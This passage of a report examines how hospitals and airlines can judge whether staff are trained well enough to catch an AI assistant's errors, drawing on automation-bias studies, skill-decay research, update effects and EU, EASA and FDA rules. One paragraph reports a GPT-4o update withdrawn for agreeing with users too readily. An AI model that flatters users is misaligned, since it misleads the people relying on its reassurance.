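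The Patient Safety method, which sets separate pass marks for essential and other items, is the most useful of the four for AI assistants. The judges classed 14 of the 48 items as essential because a mistake would put the patient at risk. When Tappan and colleagues asked what share of these a minimally competent student would get right, the judges answered 85% on average. Their estimates for the individual items averaged only 72.5%. So even the wording of the question can move the pass mark by more than 12 points.

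Judging essential items separately at least stops good performance elsewhere from hiding a dangerous gap. A nurse who documents everything perfectly but turns up the oxygen for the woman in bed 7 shouldn't pass because her average is high. In the physical therapy test, the safety score also predicted the assessors' verdicts, and adding the total score didn't significantly improve the prediction. But the estimate is very imprecise because only 12 students failed.

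The Angoff method has a more basic weakness with rare failures. Judges base their idea of minimal competence on the people they know. If most nurses currently miss a silent failure, the judges may set a mark that reflects this, whether or not it keeps patients safe. The hospital can check the mark by converting it into the number of harms it would allow. If the judges say 80% of minimally competent nurses would catch a dangerous recommendation, their standard allows four serious harms a year from the 20 dangerous recommendations.

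#### Training to a standard

In *mastery learning*, trainees practise and retake the test until they reach a set standard, so their training hours vary. The standard is usually higher than in a course with fixed hours. To set the standard for a course on opening the chest in an emergency, *Creation and Implementation of a Mastery Learning Curriculum for Emergency Department Thoracotomy* asked 17 physicians to imagine a well-prepared learner who could do the procedure safely without supervision, rather than a borderline one.

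*Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters* shows how much the pass mark affects who passes. Its judges considered 19 of 21 steps for putting on and removing protective equipment critical, and the final pass mark was 100%. Before the training, only three of 117 physicians met it, although the average score was 73%. With a conventional pass mark of 70%, many would have passed. Assessors agreed fairly well about who had done which step, though it is easier to see that someone missed a step than that they failed to consider something.

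Each retest gives people another chance to pass by luck. Someone with a one-in-five chance of passing each time has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The nurse should face a different failure each time, and her earlier results should stay on record.

Airlines have also moved towards competency-based training, which assesses what pilots can do instead of how many hours they have completed. It describes skills such as communication and workload management through behaviour an instructor can observe. Evidence-based training applies this approach to qualified pilots' regular simulator sessions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on it in 2013. Airlines use data from accidents, incidents and routine flights to choose varied scenarios, instead of repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres. Instructors then concentrate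 on each pilot's weaker competencies.

European rules require airlines that use evidence-based training to check that their instructors grade consistently. This consistency is valuable, but a few scenarios per pilot can't establish a 5% miss rate for any individual pilot. Data from past flights also contain few failures of newly introduced assistants.

### No worse than without the assistant

A hospital that can't agree on a tolerable number of harms could instead require that a trained nurse do no worse when the assistant is wrong than they would with no assistant. This allows for cases that nurses would miss even without an assistant.

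*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous item on the list of medicines. In three scenarios the students had no decision support, in three the software flagged the dangerous medicine, and in three it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines without support, 8.3% with correct support and 77.8% with faulty support.

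By this criterion the students failed by almost 29 percentage points, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The instructional video, however, had shown the alerts only working correctly. The faulty support always combined a missing alert with a false one, so the experiment can't show how much harm the missing alert did on its own. Some students may have felt they had dealt with the problem once they removed the safe medicine that the false alert had flagged.

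A pathology trial shows why it matters to compare people's performance with and without AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases both ways. With AI, 93 of their diagnoses matched a wrong AI output. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 had changed from right to wrong.

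The criterion can be too lenient. If nurses without an assistant miss half of all dangerous errors, as Lyell's students did, then nurses who do no worse with a faulty assistant may still miss ten of the 20 dangerous recommendations each year. The criterion can also be too strict. If we count only missed medicines, Lyell's software would do more good than harm if it failed in fewer than about 59% of scenarios, yet the students using it were far from meeting the criterion. The criterion therefore works best when it is used with a risk-based mark and applied to failures that could kill someone and that a nurse without an assistant would usually catch.

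#### What a trial would need

No trial can prove that two miss rates are exactly equal. The hospital has to choose a margin, such as ten percentage points, and show that nurses' miss rate with the faulty assistant isn't worse by more than that. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often find none even when the difference is large. Lyell and colleagues planned for 120 participants, each tested both ways, to detect a difference of 25 points. A margin of ten points would require a much larger trial.

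If nurses miss 20% of cases both with the faulty assistant and without any assistant, a trial with separate groups needs about 200 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the two rates match to within ten points. A margin of five points would require about 800 in each group. Few hospitals could run a trial this large alone, but a manufacturer or several hospitals together could. Testing each nurse both ways, with different patients, would reduce the numbers somewhat.

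The trial should assign nurses or cases to the conditions at random and keep the workload the same across conditions. As in the earlier ward test, the first assistant failure each nurse sees should come after a run of correct outputs. The trial should also score nurses' responses to those correct outputs, because nurses who ignore the assistant completely could otherwise meet the criterion.

If years with the assistant have weakened the staff's own skills, they may do equally badly with and without it, and so pass a test that compares them with their own unaided performance. A better baseline would be nurses on similar wards that have never used the assistant, or a miss rate measured before it was introduced. Researchers also can't measure unaided performance simply by hiding the assistant's output, because people may treat the missing output as meaningful.

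### When no feasible training is enough

Suppose the ward's nurses still miss 20% of dangerous recommendations after all the training the hospital can afford. Those misses would cause four serious harms a year instead of one. Safety engineers would try most other options before adding hours to the course. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks eliminating a hazard first and reducing it through design second, followed by protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training.

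One reason for this order is that training leaves the hazard in place. It works only if every nurse remembers the right check each time, even on the busiest night, and the hospital has to repeat the course for every new recruit and agency nurse. Software that blocks the calculation of a risk score from a four-hour-old breathing rate protects every patient from that error, whoever is on duty. An engineer can also test the block thousands of times without running surprise tests on staff.

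#### Changing the interface

A design change can still fail in unexpected ways. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious improvement of hiding the AI's predictions when they were likely to be wrong. The study asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician first handled three cases without AI. For the next six, some saw all the AI's predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to be wrong.

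| On conditions where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, as a share of patients who didn't need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the AI's predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, though they had all ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The effect could be worse in a hospital, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, which a hospital's software can't do.

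Clinicians who had used decision support before missed few extra treatments, but they were also more likely to be physicians, so their experience may not be the reason. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might help clinicians without that experience. A new interface may therefore need its own training, and the hospital should test the interface and the training together.

#### Adding a check or improving the assistant

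A second check that caught three-quarters of the dangerous recommendations that nurses miss would reduce the four harms to one, but it has to be independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, so both miss only 6% (20% of 30%). This multiplication assumes that their errors are unrelated and that the person works just as carefully with the AI as without it. Lyell's students worked less carefully with software, missing 49.1% of dangerous medicines on their own but 77.8% when the software missed them too. Multiplying the separate rates would therefore have understated the danger by more than a third.

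The same caution applies to using a second AI as the checker. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested teams of AI models on medical advice and found that review by other models didn't always help. It worked better when the final reviewer was a strong model and when the models came from different companies. A pharmacist who looks at the patient's record before seeing the recommendation may be a better check, but she costs more and has limited time for each patient.

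The hospital could also ask for a more accurate assistant. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) works out how accurate an assistant must be for a given kind of user. In his simulation, keeping novices' errors on complex tasks below 10% requires an assistant that is at least 89% accurate. That figure is only an illustration, because the data on how much people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the results of speed dates. In his main model, he also assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, which leaves out the ability to tell them apart that training is meant to teach.

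If a new version of the assistant cut the error rate from 1% to 0.25%, the ward would get five dangerous recommendations a year, and the pass mark could allow nurses to miss 20% of them. But nurses who see fewer errors might check less, so the hospital would have to test them again with the new version.

#### Narrowing the assistant's use, or withholding it

If 15 of the 20 dangerous recommendations concern oxygen for patients with chronic lung disease, the hospital can switch off oxygen suggestions for those patients. Five dangerous recommendations remain, and if nurses miss 20% of them, the result is one harm a year. The nurses then need to know that the lack of an oxygen suggestion doesn't indicate whether one of these patients needs oxygen, or the hospital will have replaced wrong advice with the kind of misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues found.

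An assistant that does well in one use still needs a new test before it is extended to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The evidence is especially thin for assistants that act on their own. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 eligible reports, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

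Withholding the assistant is the last option, and it isn't automatically the safe one. Suppose 30 patients a year would be seriously harmed without the assistant and 15 with it, including four harmed because nurses followed bad advice. Withholding it to avoid those four would result in 15 more patients being seriously harmed each year. If nothing else reduces the four, the hospital would do better to accept them openly and keep working on the design than to leave the limit at one and record its nurses as sufficiently trained.

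## How long does training stay sufficient?

A nurse who passes the ward's test in January might fail it in October. She may have forgotten what to do about a slipped probe. She may remember what to do but have stopped checking after nine months of the assistant being nearly always right. Or the hospital may have installed a new version in June that makes mistakes her course didn't cover. Each cause needs a different remedy. Practice restores a forgotten skill, but a nurse who has only stopped checking will probably do well in any practice session, and repeating the old course won't teach staff about the new version.

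### Forgetting

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on skills that people had learned and then not used. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread.

| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Under a day | None | 3 |
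| 1–7 days | 1.0 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | 1.5 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | 1.0 | 19 |
| 29–90 days | 0.7 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | 1.4 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | 1.0 | 11 |
| Over a year | 1.3 | 3 |

A loss of 1.3 standard deviations is large. It puts the average person below about 90% of people who have just finished training. (The paper says that after a year people perform at "less than 92%" of their earlier level, which seems to confuse a ranking with a score.)

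The table can't serve as a retraining schedule, though. The losses vary erratically because each row comes from different tasks, and 88% of the results come from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Arthur's team found that people lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), which matters for AI assistants because checking them is mostly mental.

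A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

But training stops being sufficient when performance falls below the pass mark, which can happen long before people have lost half of what they learned. Suppose nurses catch 50% of the sepsis cases the assistant misses before the course and 75% after it, and the pass mark is 70%. If they lose half of the 25-point gain at a steady rate over six and a half months, they fall below the mark after about 11 weeks. If the course had brought them to 80%, they would stay above it for just over four months. These figures are illustrative, because noticing a missing alert isn't a movement skill and nurses keep some of their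 skills fresh at work, but they show why a hospital should train people well past the pass mark.

#### What airline pilots keep and lose

Supervising automation every day gives people practice at some skills but not others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with parts of the automation taken away. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off, yet the group's hand-flying was mostly intact.

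Their navigation was worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four didn't set the final course printed on their chart, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

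The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally alert the crew, which made the failures close to silent. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who made no comparison. A refresher that only practised noticing failures would therefore have missed these pilots' main weakness, which was working out what had failed and acting on it.

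Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures. The study didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, which suggests that some may have stopped following what the computer was doing long before the experimenters took it away.

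#### Refreshers

Annette Kluge's research group in Bochum has tested refreshers on simulated process plants. In Frank and Kluge (2018), *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, 240 engineering students across three experiments spent two hours learning to start up a waste water plant. A week later, most had a half-hour refresher. For the refresher, some started the plant four times with the manual, some started it once as a test, and others did written exercises without touching the controls. After another week, everyone had to start the plant without help.

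| Share of possible mistakes made in the final start-up | Steps in a fixed order | Steps that depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresher | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One start-up as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Four start-ups with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Half an hour of practice roughly halved the mistakes. The practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so it's less clear that practice is better than testing. The written exercises helped least in the experiment where the steps depended on conditions. Students who had done them produced almost no purified gas, about as little as students who had no refresher. Catching an AI assistant's mistake also depends on conditions, so an annual online quiz is unlikely to help hospital staff much.

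These students were novices with two hours' training, and experienced nurses would probably forget more slowly. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) report fewer errors and faster responses after virtual-reality refreshers in the chemical industry. None of these experiments tested how long people remain able to catch an assistant's errors, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

### Habits that drift

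A refresher may do little for a nurse who remembers her training but has stopped applying it. Gouraud and colleagues describe how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours come to underestimate the chance of an error. They also cite studies in which people looked at the raw data less often when the job was automated than when they did it by hand. Most such studies last only hours, and evidence from months of real work is scarce, which is one reason a study of Polish endoscopists attracted so much attention.

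In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four centres in roughly the three months before and after AI arrived. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

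| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After AI arrived | Off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After AI arrived | On | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in one more patient than before for every 17 they examined without AI.

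#### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study is observational. The trial assigned AI to particular days, but the periods before and after AI arrived were not assigned at random, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from before AI arrived and 1,382 from after. These changes could have altered both the mix of patients and the doctors' workload.

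Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised detection. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they couldn't adjust for fatigue, or for how long doctors spent looking, because they had no data on the time taken to withdraw the camera. The two centres with the highest rates before AI fell the most, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous ones, though advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to confirm this.

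In the last row of the table, doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found without it a few months earlier, even though earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points. A change in the patients would explain this, since it would lower both of the later rates, and so would a general decline in the doctors' own searching. If that decline was real, trials comparing examinations with and without AI can overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse.

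If AI was responsible, these doctors had more likely come to search less carefully than lost their skill, so the headlines about lost skill may also have been wrong about the cause. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and after AI arrived they still did almost half of their examinations without it. They are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. A course in recognising adenomas would not make them search more carefully.

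Okumura and colleagues, by contrast, found that detection in examinations without AI held steady after their centre introduced it, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Both results could be right, since the doctors, the patients and the way each centre used AI all differed. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work for one period with regular access to AI and another without it. Until such trials are done, a hospital has good reason to measure its staff's unaided performance before introducing an assistant, so that it can later tell whether that performance has declined.

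### When the assistant changes

Even if the nurse remembers everything from training, that training can become insufficient if an update changes which cases the assistant gets wrong. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the AI less accurate as a team. In their experiments, people learned by trial and error when to override an AI's advice. When an update introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the AI, they followed its wrong advice.

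Suppose the ward assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year and is wrong in 100 of them, always because it used an out-of-date breathing rate. The nurses know about this problem and catch 90 of the errors. The new version is wrong in only 50, but 30 of those concern patients with pacemakers, for whom the old version was reliable. The nurses have no reason to suspect these errors, so they catch only 6 of the 30.

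| | Old version | New version | New version, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of an old breathing rate | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong because of a pacemaker | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that nurses follow | 10 | 26 | 5 |

The update halves the assistant's errors but more than doubles the number that get past the nurses. Once the nurses learn about pacemakers and catch 90% of those errors too, the new version is clearly better than the old one. So the hospital should accept the update, but train the nurses before switching over.

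Bansal's team proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example it is 9,870 out of 9,900, or 99.7%. Compatibility will almost always look good for an assistant that is nearly always right, so a hospital learns more from a list of the 30 cases that went from right to wrong. Developers can also penalise new errors when they build an update, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

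#### Updates to language models

Language models make this harder because an update can change how they respond to almost any request. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave identical questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A user who had learned that this instruction improved the answers would have kept typing it after it had become less effective. Both versions are long obsolete, but the problem isn't specific to them. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues reported in 2024 that updates to the models underlying specialised systems turned some correct answers into wrong ones across a range of tasks, and that a new training method could prevent up to 40%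 of these reversals.

An update can also change the assistant's manner. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model agreed with users too readily. The company said its standard tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. If the ward's nurses had learned to ask a language model whether there was any reason to doubt their plan, such an update would have made its reassurance much less reliable, and nothing on the screen would have shown the change.

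A hospital can look for such changes by keeping a few hundred past cases, including all the known failures, and running them through each new version before nurses use it. This only works if the supplier announces updates and lets customers delay them. Otherwise, the hospital can't be sure its nurses are still using the version they trained on.

### Checking people at work

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work with *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener either that the threat she reported was artificial or what she missed. This lets the airport measure how often screeners detect objects that hardly ever turn up, and it gives screeners practice and feedback.

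Showing people rare things more often should itself help them notice those things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback could reduce misses afterwards, when targets were rare again.

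In a similar hospital study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%. The study didn't involve an AI assistant, but the result matters for how far to trust a simulator test. The earlier test-size calculation used a guess that people might miss twice as many failures at work as in a test, and these radiologists missed two and a half times as many.

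Planting cases suits work where people judge stored images, but it suits the ward much less. Nobody could ethically suppress a real sepsis alert to see whether a nurse notices the sepsis, and a false alert might draw her away from someone who needs her or lead her to treat a patient unnecessarily. The hospital could plant recorded cases in work that nurses do away from the bedside, such as reviewing the previous night's alerts. To test bedside work, it could run unannounced drills with a mannequin in an empty bed while a colleague covers the nurse's patients.

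With 30 nurses and one planted case each per month, the ward would collect 360 results a year. Ordinary work would produce about 20 dangerous recommendations in that time, and the ward might never find out about those the nurses followed. But planted cases cover only failures that somebody has thought of. Staff can also learn to recognise them if, for instance, an artificial knife has unnaturally sharp edges or the same recorded patient reappears. If managers use the results to discipline people, nurses will focus on spotting the tests.

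#### Simulator checks and override logs

Airline pilots usually return to the simulator every six to twelve months. A hospital could do the same, and could use the simulator to stage failures that would be too dangerous to introduce during real work. Simulator sessions are better at revealing forgotten skills than drifting habits, because everyone behaves more carefully during a session. Casner's results with pilots are also a reason not to repeat the same few failures each year.

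The records of when nurses override the assistant cost almost nothing to collect, and can reveal a drift in habits. If the assistant is wrong in 1% of recommendations but nurses override only 0.4%, they must be following at least 60 of every 100 wrong ones, even if every override is correct. In general, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and followed is at least

*e* − *o*,

where *e* is the assistant's error rate and *o* is the override rate.

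A high override rate is harder to interpret. In a 2014 study of outpatient medication alerts by Karen Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A ward could have an override rate of 1% and still reject good advice and follow bad advice. Reviewers therefore need to look at the overrides, a random sample of accepted recommendations, and patients who deteriorated without an alert.

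### What should trigger retraining

A fixed annual refresher is easy to administer and makes sense as a backstop, but certain events should prompt action sooner. If a nurse's assistant changes in February, a refresher later in the year comes too late. The annual refresher may also waste the time of a nurse who caught a planted failure the week before.

| Event | What to check first | Who needs training, and in what |
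|---|---|---|
| New model version | Which stored cases went from right to wrong | Every user, in any new pattern of errors, before the switch |
| New patient group, equipment or way of working | The assistant's error rate in the new setting | The staff affected, in new failures and changed error rates |
| A newly reported kind of failure | Whether it can recur, and whether a design change can stop it | Every user, in one or two staged examples |
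| Long absence | A short test with staged failures | The returning user, in whatever she missed |
| More misses in planted cases, or fewer overrides | Whether the assistant, the workload or people's habits have changed | Depends on the cause |

A change in patients can matter as much as a new version of the software. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the system was raising spurious alerts. Staff had presumably learned how far to trust the alerts with a different mix of patients, but switching the system off was better than teaching them to ignore it.

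When someone reports a new kind of failure, warning staff quickly matters more than polishing the warning. A two-minute description at the next shift handover can alert nurses that the assistant is misreading pacemakers. But most of the Berlin students who had only heard a warning didn't notice the first time the system failed to raise an alarm, so the hospital should follow the description with a staged case within a few weeks.

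No good evidence supports a particular cut-off for long absence. In the earlier example, nurses who left the course five points above the pass mark fell below it after 11 weeks, so three months might be a reasonable starting point. The hospital can adjust it after seeing how returning nurses do. A nurse who comes back from nine months' leave may have forgotten some of her training, and the assistant may have changed twice while she was away. She should learn about the changes before she takes the test, or she could fail it for errors that nobody has told her about.

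## What do laws and regulators require, and do they define sufficient training?

A hospital has to adopt the tests and retraining triggers described so far only if the law requires them, and legal requirements differ widely between sectors. To compare these requirements, it helps to ask who needs training, what they must learn, whether the training must cover the system's failures, and whether anyone must show that users can do the job.

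Testing each rule against a bad course also helps. In a bad version of the earlier exercise with 50 recorded patients, the ward assistant is right about every patient, the nurses take a short quiz, and the hospital records them as trained. A good rule would stop the hospital from relying on this course.

| Rules | Who needs training | In what | Must it cover failures? | Must users show competence? |
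|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Anyone who uses AI on an organisation's behalf | AI literacy | Not specifically | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet in application) | People who oversee high-risk systems | Whatever oversight requires | By implication | They must be competent, but there is no set test |
| EASA's guidance on AI in aviation (not binding) | Pilots, controllers and other end users | New skills, and responding to the system's warnings | Mainly failures that the system detects | Through existing licences |
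| US guidance on medical devices (not binding) | People in the manufacturer's test, if real users would get training | Using the device | If the response to a failure counts as a critical task | Only the people in the test |
| US nuclear power rules | Control room operators and other key staff | Tasks identified by analysing the job | Yes | Yes, each licensed operator, repeatedly |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Operators and commanders | Capabilities, limitations and tactics | Limitations, including those an enemy might exploit | For some systems, before first use |

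### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. A hospital that uses the ward assistant is a deployer.

Article 4 is the Act's broadest training duty because it isn't limited to risky systems. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others using AI on their behalf, but didn't define "sufficient". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that each person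 reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

So the hospital's bad course would probably satisfy Article 4, and so might a general lecture that never mentions the ward assistant. This was nearly true before the amendment, since the European Commission had already advised employers in 2025 that they didn't need to test their staff's knowledge of AI or obtain certificates. Such a light duty makes sense because Article 4 also covers clerks who use a chatbot to draft letters, and testing every clerk on staged failures would be a waste.

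Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limitations, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, and disregard or override its output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

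A lawyer could argue that the bad course breaches Article 26, because oversight includes spotting anomalies and nobody learns to do that from 50 cases that contain none. The hospital could reply that its nurses had read about anomalies in the manual. The Act contains no test that an inspector could use to decide between them. The provision on automation bias is weaker still, since people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. The Berlin students who overlooked the first missed alarm had heard a warning that day, and the physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of AI training.

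It is also unclear who counts as overseeing the assistant. A hospital might assign oversight to a senior doctor who reviews the logs each morning, and treat the nurses as ordinary users. Only Article 4 would then cover the training of the nurse who is alone with eight patients at night. The wording doesn't clearly exclude this reading, though it defeats the purpose of Article 14, because a doctor who reads the logs in the morning can't override an oxygen suggestion made during the night.

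#### What the amended Act postpones and leaves out

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the Omnibus moved the start of the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The ward assistant would more likely be high-risk because it is a medical device, in which case the duties start on 2 August 2028. The original Act also exempted most systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly, but set a separate deadline for those used by public authorities.

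Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also includes a new power for the Commission to limit certain articles where a product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies, and medical devices could be among the products covered. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign trained people even if medical device law replaced the provider's duties under Article 14.

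The Act's definitions also leave out how well a system and its users perform together. The Act defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an assistant can perform well even if its users catch hardly any of its errors. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An update that replaces errors about old breathing rates with errors about pacemakers might not qualify, especially if the provider had planned for regular updates.

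The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is more promising, because it includes misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions require nurses to check the record before acting on an alert, the provider should expect some to stop checking after months of correct alerts. The Act's risk management rules require providers to consider foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, to offer deployers training. A demanding regulator could use these rules to ask for evidence that the training works, but the rules don't require the provider to test nurses on a silent failure.

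### Aviation

The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own regulators. For high-risk systems in products covered by a separate list of laws, including aviation legislation, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Articles 4, 14 and 26 aren't among them. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, expected the requirements for high-risk systems to enter aviation law through later rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In the final Act, those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26. Aviation law would therefore adopt the duty to design for oversight but rely on existing licences to ensure that users are competent.

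The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, contains several objectives for training. Developers should identify the new skills users will need, assess whether the system could cause them to lose old ones, and use training to address both. Users should learn procedures for responding when the system warns that it is outside its intended conditions or has low confidence in its output. Airlines and other organisations should adapt their training to AI and make sure that licences take AI into account.

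The paper also has objectives for managing errors, mainly the user's mistakes, which the design should make less likely and easier to recover from. If the system fails, the objectives are for it to diagnose the problem, show the user the relevant information, propose a solution and help carry it out.

These requirements are sensible, but they work best for failures that the system can detect. COMBI, the diversion assistant, may be able to warn the pilots if it stops halfway through a search, but not if it uses a fuel figure from half an hour ago, because the software detects no fault. A course could teach pilots to respond to every warning COMBI can give and still leave them unprepared for failures that trigger no warning. Kirwan's requirements from the HAIKU project come closer to covering these failures, since they include showing users examples of incorrect advice in the simulator.

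The concept paper isn't law. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although the agency can already refer to it in certification projects. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, that turns much of this material into draft specifications. Comments closed in February 2026, and the proposal doesn't seem to have become binding. EASA also planned a second proposal to connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Until they are connected, the specifications won't change what a pilot has to demonstrate.

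To fly a particular type of airliner, pilots have to pass a skill test that includes abnormal and emergency procedures, and they face regular checks afterwards. A course in which nothing went wrong would therefore not be enough. But the examiner might never test how pilots respond to a wrong recommendation from COMBI, because an engine failure would satisfy the requirement for an emergency. The 737 MAX pilots held valid licences, although regulators had not required their training to cover MCAS.

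### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses training through its guidance to device manufacturers. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should test, before a device goes on sale, whether people can use it safely. The tests focus on *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or not at all.

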